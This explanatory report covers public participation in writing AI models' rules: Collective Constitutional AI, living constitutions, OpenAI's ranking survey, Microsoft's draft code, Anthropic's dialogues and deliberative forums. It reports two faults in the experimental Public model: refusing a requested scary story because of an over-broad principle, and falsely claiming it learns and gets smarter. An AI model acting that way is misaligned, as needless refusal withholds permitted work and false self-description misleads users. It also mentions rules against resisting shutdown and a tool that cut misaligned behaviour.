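The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The Standard model's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, was 22 points higher, which means that raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe that gap as only just statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference in either helpfulness or harmlessness.

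The Public model's best result was on social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer a question. The Public model was less biased than the Standard one in all nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small. Because only one model was trained on each constitution, it is hard to know how much of the difference would remain if the training were repeated.

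OpinionQA, a test based on US opinion surveys, measures how closely a model's answers match those of different political groups. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the public's constitution did not change that balance. The Public model's answers were also two to three percentage points less like those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which is consistent with the public's request for an impartial model. A representative sample of the public can therefore produce a model whose answers don't resemble the public's, and the people in the sample may be happy with that.

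None of these tests measures whether the Public model followed its principles. The closest evidence comes from prompts that the researchers wrote to draw out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, the Public model explained the evidence that it happened, while the Standard model declined to take a view. When asked for a very scary story, the Standard model told one and the Public model refused, in line with its principle of choosing the response that is "least scary". The people who supported that principle probably didn't intend it to rule out scary stories. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said "Absolutely!" and claimed to be getting smarter all the time, following a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". The Standard model correctly said that it could not learn from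 conversations.

Participants could easily have caught both mistakes if someone had shown them the answers, but they had no further part in the process after the voting ended.

### Living constitutions

Collective Constitutional AI collected opinions once and left out the principles on which people disagreed. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, try to fix both problems. They are writing about national models, such as one that Denmark might build for its public services, and want citizens to keep revising the model's constitution after its launch. They set out five principles for such a document:

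- **Iterative:** people can revise it through a known procedure, and every change is public.
- **Modular:** it has separate sections, so that changing the rules on medical questions doesn't mean reopening the rest.
- **Justifiable:** each provision comes with its source and the reasons for it. Beltoft and colleagues complain that Claude's 2026 constitution relies on Anthropic's own arguments, where the 2023 version drew on outside documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights.
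- **Positional:** readers can see who wrote it and for whom.
- **Legitimate:** representatives of everyone it affects have a real part in writing it.

The most useful idea is a way to record disagreement. A joint committee of citizens and developers would mark each provision as settled, underdetermined or contested. A settled provision has general agreement. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a note of who supports each and why. All versions have equal standing in the document.

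A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it persisted after an informed discussion, was shared by a recognisable group of people, and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle. A dispute over how a hiring tool should treat career breaks could qualify, unlike one over the tool's accuracy.

Under this scheme, the two statements about liberty and the common good could both have stayed in the constitution. It would also leave a record that anyone could check to see whether the same group's view kept ending up as the minority version, and ask why. The scheme is less clear about what the model should do with a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues list several options, including presenting the range of views, using the main version as a default, and passing the decision to a person. They leave the choice to whoever trains or deploys the model,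 which gives a good deal of power back to the developer.

### Simulating bad faith

Open participation also lets in people who want to wreck the process. Anthropic's project relied on screening and moderation to deal with them. Beltoft and colleagues instead simulated 1,000 citizens and varied the share who acted in bad faith.

In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision, which the program has secretly labelled harmful or harmless. A 50-seat committee, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens, then votes. Honest members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, while bad-faith members vote for harmful proposals 95% of the time. In a "capture" attack, bad-faith citizens mostly propose harmful provisions. In a "dilution" attack, they overload the committee with false claims that provisions are contested. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the provisions in the final document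 are harmless.

At least 95% of runs succeeded until bad-faith citizens made up more than 55% of the population in a capture attack, 80% in a dilution attack, and 65% in a mixture of the two. Those figures sound impressively high, but they rest on an assumption that every developer on the committee is honest. A harmful proposal needs 25 votes. If there are b bad-faith members, it can expect 0.95 × b votes from them and 0.15 × (50 − b) from honest members who make a mistake. The total reaches 25 when b is about 22. With honest developers in 25 seats, bad-faith citizens would need 22 of the other 25. With no developers on the committee, they would need 22 of 50. (Runs start to fail before the average committee reaches that point, because an unlucky draw can seat extra bad-faith members and close votes can go the wrong way.)

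The same assumption explains the finding that giving developers 75% of the seats almost eliminates failure. Honest people can't lose a vote when they hold three-quarters of the seats. If the developers in the simulation had been the ones acting in bad faith, giving them more seats would have made failure more likely. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that more developer seats mean less power for citizens. They also list developers' honesty among their simplifying assumptions, though it is a strong assumption to make about a company with a product to sell.

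A simulation is better at showing how the parts of a procedure interact. In this one, the committee was too slow even when everyone was honest. It could handle only 20 items per round, and by the end an average of 465 were waiting and 23% of the harmless proposals had not made it into the document. The simulation also shows that a typical result can hide frequent failures. When 60% of citizens carried out a capture attack, the median run ended with a document that was 98% harmless, yet more than a quarter of the runs failed.

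The simulation can't show how real people would behave. Its bad-faith citizens never coordinate, whereas those in an actual campaign would. Each provision has a correct classification as harmful or harmless, but people on a real committee would often disagree about what counts as harm. The researchers chose the 85% accuracy figure, and nobody has measured how well citizens or developers can predict a sentence's effect on a model. The principle about scary responses probably looked harmless to most of the people who voted for it.

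The researchers also did not train a model on a living constitution, so their proposal has less evidence behind it than Anthropic's experiment, which produced a model to test. And even if a committee follows every step of the procedure, the developer can ignore what it writes. Beltoft and colleagues say that this kind of participation-washing is hard to prevent through design, and that they can only urge developers to take people's contributions seriously.

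## How AI companies consult people on their models' rules

The 2023 public constitution guided only an experimental model. Commercial models follow documents that company staff write, and three companies have consulted outsiders about those documents. OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank a chatbot's answers and looked for places where their rankings conflicted with its Model Spec. Microsoft published a complete draft of its rules and invited comments. Anthropic invited clergy, philosophers and other scholars to discuss how good character forms.

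### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

OpenAI began with a simpler method, inviting comments when it published the first Model Spec in 2024 through a web form that stayed open until 22 May, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be useful to know "when something is a bug vs. a decision". But a form like this mostly attracts people willing to read a long policy document, who probably don't have much in common with the average ChatGPT user.

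For its August 2025 study, OpenAI itself recruited participants living in 19 countries. About a third were in the United States, leaving an average of roughly 37 people in each of the other countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants evaluated answers to prompts and did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response, and showed participants four answers to each. Three covered a range of realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

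Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that astrology can predict illness, and a participant ranks four responses: the essay, the essay with a note about the evidence, an explanation of why the claim is false, and a refusal. If she ranks the essay with the note first and the refusal last, she has taken a position on how a model should handle pseudoscience without needing to know what the Model Spec says about it. She has also seen what her preference looks like in practice, unlike the people who voted for the "least scary" principle in Anthropic's experiment.

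OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and told it to rank the same answers by the document's rules. OpenAI calls this tool the Model Spec Ranker. A disagreement between the ranker and the participants suggested that the rules might need to change.

### What 80% agreement means

On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the Model Spec's principles of honesty and humility, fairness, and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

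The 80% figure is easier to interpret as a count of pairs. Four answers make six pairs. If a participant and the ranker order the answers identically except for swapping the middle two, their orders match on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A random order would match on half the pairs on average. Counted this way, 80% means that the ranker reversed slightly more than one pair per prompt on average.

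No set of rules could reach 100% agreement, because people disagree with each other. If 70 out of 100 participants prefer one answer to another, a ranker can agree with at most 70 of them about that pair. So the remaining 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the Model Spec conflicts with public opinion. OpenAI also chose prompts on which people were likely to differ, so agreement on ordinary requests may well be higher.

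The ranker is a bigger problem for the 80% figure. OpenAI concedes that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that a different model might rank the answers differently. For example, two careful readers could apply the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" differently to the same political essay. The ranker had also been trained on data about human preferences before OpenAI gave it the Model Spec, so its rankings may match people's partly because of that training. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the written rules. Without that comparison, the 80% is only weak evidence that the public would endorse the text.

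The results for individual principles depend on another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which rated how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Model Spec from 1 to 5. OpenAI counted only conversations rated 5. This excludes conversations that barely touch on a principle, but a mistaken rating can still assign evidence to the wrong principle.

### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

A set of rankings does not contain a new rule, so someone has to infer one. OpenAI tried two ways of doing this.

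In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and the participants' explanations, then proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI tested each change with the ranker and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The model read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns in one variant, and read one conversation at a time in another so that it could consider subtler points. The two variants produced many of the same proposals.

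In the other version, a researcher read through the participants' preferences as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to each proposal. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can read only so many explanations, and OpenAI wants to consult many more people.

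The automated version selects wording that makes one particular model's rankings agree with the public's judgments, but another model might interpret the same wording differently. A proposal can therefore pass the test because of how that one model interprets it, and adding participants would not fix this. The researcher's version avoids some of this problem but relies on one person's interpretation of what hundreds of people meant.

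OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. It lists this among the study's limitations, along with the small sample and the influence of its choice of prompts. It also says that an update process with many automated parts may not have enough legitimacy, because people may find those parts hard to interpret. Showing the final proposals to even a hundred of the original participants would have helped with both problems and taken little work compared with the rest of the study.

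### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, which improve the wording where the Model Spec's principles already support what participants want, and changes of principle, for cases where the principles don't support it. Company reviewers then considered the proposals alongside safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

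OpenAI was less likely to change rules with higher authority, so the public had the most influence over defaults and the least over hard rules. This is a sensible safety precaution, since a survey of 1,000 people is a poor reason to relax a rule about weapons. It's less helpful to people affected by someone else's use of a chatbot, because they can't adjust that user's settings. A person targeted for harassment, for example, depends on rules that the harasser can't change either.

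OpenAI was cautious mainly because participants had judged conversations one at a time. A participant might see nothing wrong with a chatbot writing a persuasive political message for one voter, but feel differently about a campaign using it to send a million messages, each tailored to its reader. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants judged without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

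These are real risks, and a ranking of four answers can't show what participants think about them. But OpenAI chose that format, and it could have explained the risks to participants and asked them to rank the answers again. If they had still wanted the more permissive rule, OpenAI would have had to reject an informed opinion. The company accepts that it needs methods that give people more context and time.

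The study also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that their disagreements matter too and can reflect cultural divisions, so no single default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults based on different values. That might work for tone or for sexual content between adults, where each user can choose a version, but it would not settle how a model should treat people outside the conversation, because they would be subject to a version someone else chose.

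OpenAI called the study a first iteration and said it wanted to include more people. In March 2026, it still described collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms it was investing in, but did not mention a second survey.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on the full text of its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, according to Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft covers MAI models, which Microsoft builds itself. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Staff had worked on it for five to six months, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

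Before publishing its draft code of conduct, Microsoft consulted experts in fields such as law, ethics and linguistics, and held focus groups with members of the public, according to *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026). It then gave everyone else six weeks to respond.

Much of the draft is about human control. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), MAI models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Any AI systems they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions and work within safety limits at least as strict as their own. Few members of the public are likely to object to these rules.

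Other parts of the draft are more open to argument. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's analysis for organisations that deploy AI, describes a chain of command with the code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Operators are the businesses and individuals that build products on MAI models. A model must also fail at a task if success would "meaningfully" violate the code. That word leaves room for minor violations, and a commenter could reasonably ask who decides which ones are minor.

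Suppose the employer in the earlier example ran its hiring tool on an MAI model. The employer would be the operator and the recruiter the user, but the applicant would have no place in the chain of command. A group representing applicants could use the consultation to ask for a rule barring operators from telling a model to hide the reasons for a ranking. OpenAI's participants could not have made that request unless one of the prompts raised the issue.

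A complete draft also lets people challenge a company's assumptions. Microsoft's code states that AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights, as Tilo notes. Some philosophers would dispute both claims, and they can write to Microsoft to explain why, which they couldn't do by ranking chatbot answers.

Microsoft also asked for comments early enough that they could influence its code before any model was trained on it. The company was not yet using the code for training, and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). OpenAI, by comparison, says its Model Spec describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, so people who comment on it are usually trying to change rules that are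 already in use.

### Who answers a consultation

A consultation open to anyone may still draw responses from only a narrow group. Reading 37 pages, finding the clauses that matter and writing a useful response could easily take a day. A company that builds products on MAI models can pay a lawyer to do this, but a rejected job applicant would have to use her own time, after first finding out that the employer used an MAI model. OpenAI's recruited sample was small, but it included people who would not have volunteered to read a policy document.

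The code does not apply to other models that Microsoft uses or hosts, and it does not change anyone's duties under the law or a contract, as Hennis points out. A complaint about an answer from a Microsoft product may therefore concern a model that the code doesn't cover. Microsoft also describes the code as a north star and does not guarantee that its current models meet it.

The six weeks for comments, counted from 14 September, ended on 26 October. Neither a revised code nor a summary of the responses seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the comments made any difference. Microsoft cited recent hacking by AI agents as proof that there was "no time to waste". That is a good reason to finish the code quickly, but the company could publish the responses, or a list of the main objections, without delaying the revision.

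### Anthropic's invited conversations

For its 2026 dialogues, Anthropic met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups over several months, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. It says it also sought a range of political beliefs. It did not recruit a public sample or publish a draft for comment.

The meetings grew out of the work on Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Outside experts from various fields and traditions gave feedback on the values in it. Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic consulted people it had chosen and published the result afterwards. The dialogues took place after publication, so they can influence only future versions.

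Changes to the constitution could have large effects. Askell and colleagues call it the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and aim to keep all their other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic hopes the dialogues might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests, but does not commit to changing anything.

Anthropic started by consulting people from religious and philosophical traditions because these traditions have a long history of thought about how people become good. It wanted advice on which traits to aim for in Claude and how to make them hold up under pressure, for instance when a user wants flattery. It says it does not want to align Claude with any single tradition.

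One conversation, with a group of scholars working on neuroscience and character formation, led to an experiment. The scholars repeatedly raised the role that other people play in moral development. A mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar might help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

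Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures, and it hasn't yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

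This is the clearest case in the three consultations of an outsider's idea leading to a result that people can describe. It's also quite different from public input into rules, because the scholars were useful for what they knew about how character develops, and their idea would be just as useful if they represented nobody. A handful of scholars and clergy may be a poor guide to what the members of their congregations expect from an AI system.

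Anthropic also uses the meetings to explain how AI is developing, what effects it expects and how it thinks society should reduce the risks. That gives people who know little about AI a better basis for their advice. They also hear Anthropic's account of the problem while they are forming a view of its rules.

Anthropic next plans to meet groups including legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and to discuss work and the distribution of power as well as character. It doesn't mention people already affected by an AI system's decisions, such as benefits claimants, who could tell it a good deal about the distribution of power.

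### Tracing a comment to a change

All three companies kept the final decision for themselves. They differ more in how much an outsider can check afterwards.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 recruited people | Anyone who chose to respond | Invited scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists |
| What they responded to | Sets of four answers | The full draft code | Questions about good character |
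| Who chose the questions | OpenAI | Microsoft wrote the draft, and respondents chose what to raise | Anthropic |
| Who decided | Reviewers inside OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Reasons for decisions | Published for some | None apparent by early December | None published for changes to the constitution |
| Can an outsider trace a comment to a change? | Partly | Not yet | Only to one experiment |

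OpenAI published its data, so anyone can check whether participants preferred the kind of answer that a new rule calls for, but not whether the participants caused the change. The reviewers were also considering product changes already under way, so a rule that matches the survey might have changed without it. The best evidence of influence would be a rule that OpenAI had meant to keep but dropped because of the survey, and only people inside the company would know about that.

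The effect of ordinary feedback is harder to trace. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, which it receives through forms, published criticism and organised consultations. It also releases the document openly, so outsiders can see what changed between versions. But a sentence that changes a month after someone complains about it may have changed for an unrelated reason.

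Readers will be able to compare Microsoft's revised code with the draft and see every change, but they won't know whether a clause changed because of a member of the public or a large customer. Outsiders can't even begin to trace the influence of Anthropic's dialogues, because the company hasn't named the groups or published what they told it.

A US federal agency that consults on a new rule generally has to respond to the significant comments it receives, and a court can set the rule aside if it doesn't. AI companies have no such duty when they revise their models' rules, but they could publish a list of the main points people raised, with a decision and a reason for each. Beltoft and colleagues ask for something close to this in their plan for living constitutions.

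Such a list would also make awkward comments harder to ignore. A company could still reject them, but it would have to say so where the commenters could see it.

### Companies as authors

The Lawfare essay objects that Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" makes it easy to overstate the document's legitimacy. A country's constitution limits the people who govern, and in many countries independent courts can enforce it against them. Anthropic can amend its own text, and users and other affected people cannot go to court to argue that the company has broken it.

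OpenAI also likens its Model Spec to a constitution combined with case law, since general principles need specific rulings for situations nobody foresaw. It adds that published rules restrain whoever changes them, because any change has to be explicit. This does restrain the company, but only weakly, since nobody outside it has to consent to the change.

Companies have a reasonable case for writing rules for their models. A developer that published no rules would still have to choose which behaviours to train, and the public would know less about its choices. Publishing the rules also lets people tell whether a bad answer is a mistake or company policy, so an applicant who learns that a model did what its rules required knows to object to the rules.

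OpenAI argues that even a highly capable model needs detailed rules, because intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what counts as safe, and people would have no specific text to debate. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be deciding a very wide range of moral questions. It prefers to let users and businesses choose within limits.

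This limits OpenAI's moral influence but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to set the limits and the defaults. A company that decides whether a chatbot should help start a tobacco business or write erotica takes a moral position either way. OpenAI introduced its survey by saying that no "single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it still made these decisions itself, with more information from the survey.

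The companies' arguments are therefore good reasons for a developer to write down and publish its rules, but much weaker reasons for it to have the last word. The better argument for that is the practical one that developers know about risks survey participants can't see, and have to build something that works. If a public vote required a rule that a model couldn't follow reliably, the result might be worse for everyone.

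But developers also have interests of their own. OpenAI says one of the three goals in the Model Spec's opening section is to maintain "OpenAI's license to operate". This is a sensible goal, since a company can't help anybody if governments shut it down or the public turns against it. It also gives OpenAI a reason to reject a proposal that would benefit users or affected parties but embarrass the company. When OpenAI rejects something its participants wanted, outsiders can read its stated reasons, but they can't see how much the company's own interests influenced the review.

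## Deliberative panels and citizens' assemblies

The people in OpenAI's survey judged one conversation at a time, and the company said afterwards that it needed methods that gave people more context. Deliberative panels try to provide that context. Organisers choose a group that mirrors a population, give its members balanced information, and let them question experts and talk to each other before giving their views. The results estimate what the population would think if everyone had a few days to look into the subject, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think now, even if they have never considered the subject before.

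### How a panel works

Many panels begin with a lottery. The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households and ask who would like to take part. Few people reply, and those who do tend to have more education and more interest in the subject than average. The organisers therefore hold a second draw among the volunteers, with quotas so that the final group matches the census on characteristics such as age, sex, education and region.

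Suppose 400 people volunteer for a 40-seat panel on hiring software, and 300 of them have degrees. If 40% of the population has a degree, an education quota gives graduates 16 seats and everyone else 24. A graduate volunteer then has about a 5% chance of a seat (16 in 300), and a non-graduate volunteer has a 24% chance (24 in 100). The quota gives the panel the right number of graduates, but its non-graduates are still the unusual people who answered a letter about hiring software.

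Unlike an open invitation, a lottery can send letters to applicants who don't know that software ranked them. But a small panel may still miss them. If hiring tools have rejected 2% of the population, a random draw of 40 people has about a 45% chance of including no one the tools rejected. An employer could avoid this by drawing the panel from its own list of past applicants.

The organisers then write briefing papers that set out the arguments for and against each option, and an outside committee checks them for balance. Members discuss the papers in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop anyone from dominating. Each group agrees on questions for experts who hold competing views. The experts answer in front of everyone, the groups resume their discussions, and the cycle repeats for each topic.

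Deliberative polls produce ratings, while citizens' assemblies produce written recommendations. Members of a poll fill in the same questionnaire before and after the event, which shows how far their ratings moved, and they don't have to agree on anything. Members of an assembly meet over several days, often spread across months, and can suggest something that nobody had put to them. An assembly on hiring software, for example, could suggest letting applicants correct their details before a recruiter sees the ranking. A poll can only measure support for proposals already on the questionnaire, but researchers can give the same questionnaire to people who didn't attend and so find out how much difference the discussion made.

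### Meta's forum on chatbots

The most detailed results on AI come from a deliberative poll that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend deliberating on 38 proposals for how chatbots should behave. The proposals covered, among other things, whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, seem human, risk giving offence or take part in a romance. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in their own language, and rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

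The small groups met by video on a Stanford platform that facilitated the discussions automatically. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had said nothing, intervened when someone was rude, and helped each group write its questions for the experts.

To recruit participants, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people choose to join, instead of drawing households by lottery. About a third were interested in the forum. The organisers invited most of them, and 39% of those invited took part, fewer than one in ten of the people surveyed. YouGov then weighted the results to match each country's population on age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the findings apply to the general public of all four countries.

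That conclusion is too strong. Weighting can give more influence to the few less-educated people who took part, but it can't add the views of people who avoid online surveys or don't want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests they were more interested in AI than the wider public.

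Opinion changed most clearly on privacy. Participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%. Support for using past conversations if the user knew about it and could delete the history rose in all four countries, to between 78% and 88%.

Some other shifts were less predictable. The share of American participants who wanted chatbots to state in every reply that they were bots fell from a third before the event to 19% afterwards, and in Spain it fell from 22% to 6%. Many participants came to prefer occasional reminders or a notice at registration. In Spain, support for chatbots that seem human rose from 38% to 54%, while the other three countries remained divided.

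### Comparing participants with a control group

People can change their answers between two surveys without attending anything, because of the news or because the first survey made them think. The researchers therefore gave both surveys to 1,108 people who took no part in the forum. The effect of deliberation is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect = (participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before)

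| Proposal | Country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's own country | Germany | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
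| Keep a chatbot with an entertaining personality to that role | Spain | +0.90 | +0.44 | +0.46 |

In the United States, the control group also turned against the secret use of past conversations, so more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened without the forum. In Germany, the largest effect was on support for national sources, but participants' support rose only a little, and about half of the effect came from a fall in the control group's support.

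The published comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 results. Of these, 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but it had no clear effect in about four cases out of five. In most cases, an ordinary survey would have given a similar answer for much less money. The Stanford team points out that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is also worth knowing about. A company can rely on such an opinion more than on a first reaction.

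The control group is also an imperfect match. About 74% of its members completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part. Everyone who took part was willing to give up a weekend, but many in the control group might not have been. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone deliberated. Subtracting the earlier ratings removes a fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference in how readily their members change their minds. A future forum could address this by inviting the control group to a weekend on an unrelated subject.

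National averages also don't show some large shifts within age groups. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for the secret use of past conversations fell by about 30 percentage points, although that group had only about 50 participants. In the United States, participants under 45 were much more willing than older ones to let users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and the discussions narrowed this gap only slightly.

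### Later forums and their effect on products

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, with roughly 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants discussed how AI agents (systems that can plan and act on someone's behalf) should give people proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, particularly if users can see and control this. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

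In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a deliberative forum. It had 503 participants from the United States and India, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefing papers, and some also served as expert speakers.

The companies asked how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these when an agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted an agent to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their language or location.

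That last finding is specific enough for a company to implement and for an outsider to check. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a page updated in March 2026, lists the findings but doesn't name a product that changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance" of areas the company was already working on, which is poor evidence that the public influenced anything.

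After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acted on the results, and the lab planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done. Both are good ideas. The 2023 forum offers an easy test of Meta's promise. At least 73% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and avoid romance, and Meta could say whether it adopted that rule for its own chatbots and, if not, why.

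Panels can also be organized independently of companies. In late 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. They followed a week of public events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations, including a continuing role for citizens in governing AI. They were freer than Meta's participants to decide what to say, but the government had not commissioned their advice and had no obligation to respond. The panel was also too small to represent a country of 67 million people.

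### Proposals for permanent and global assemblies

All these panels met once and then disbanded. Several campaigners and scholars now want a permanent one, preferably with members from all over the world. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argued that such a body could bring public voices into a debate that had very few. They noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate change as its first subject.

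The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Connected by Data runs its secretariat for now. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It then held workshops to design a toolkit that local groups could use to run their own assemblies. The Global Dialogue proposal is the most modest of the 2026 proposals and probably the easiest to carry out, since it would add citizens to a meeting governments already plan to hold.

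Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, has a much larger plan. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who specialises in citizens' assemblies. She wants the public to write a global constitution for AI in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
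2. People from different countries would discuss the draft with each other online and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier versions.

Landemore doesn't expect courts to enforce the constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which campaigners can still cite against them. She adds that a country that refuses to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But the constitution would restrain the same governments and companies that control the research and the chips, so it isn't clear who would impose this penalty.

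She also tells Meta to turn its forums into a standing institution instead of "a couple of one-off pilots". As evidence that assemblies can work, she cites Ireland's citizens' assemblies and France's Citizens' Convention on Climate. In both countries, the government commissioned the work and had to answer publicly for what it did with the recommendations. No government had that role in any of the forums on AI.

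### An assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explain why the two leaders may not manage to slow it. To help, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

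They describe the race as a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after it.

As an invented example, suppose a country gains 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 6 if it races, whatever the rival does, and nothing if it slows down alone. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, then slowing down is worth 10 × p on average, which is better than racing only when p is above 0.6. A country that puts the chance at 50% will race, and one that puts it at 70% will slow down. A country can therefore switch from racing to slowing down just by becoming more confident that its rival will slow down, without anyone being punished.

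Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's, which would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict. An assembly that represented the whole world and answered to no company or government might be a better witness.

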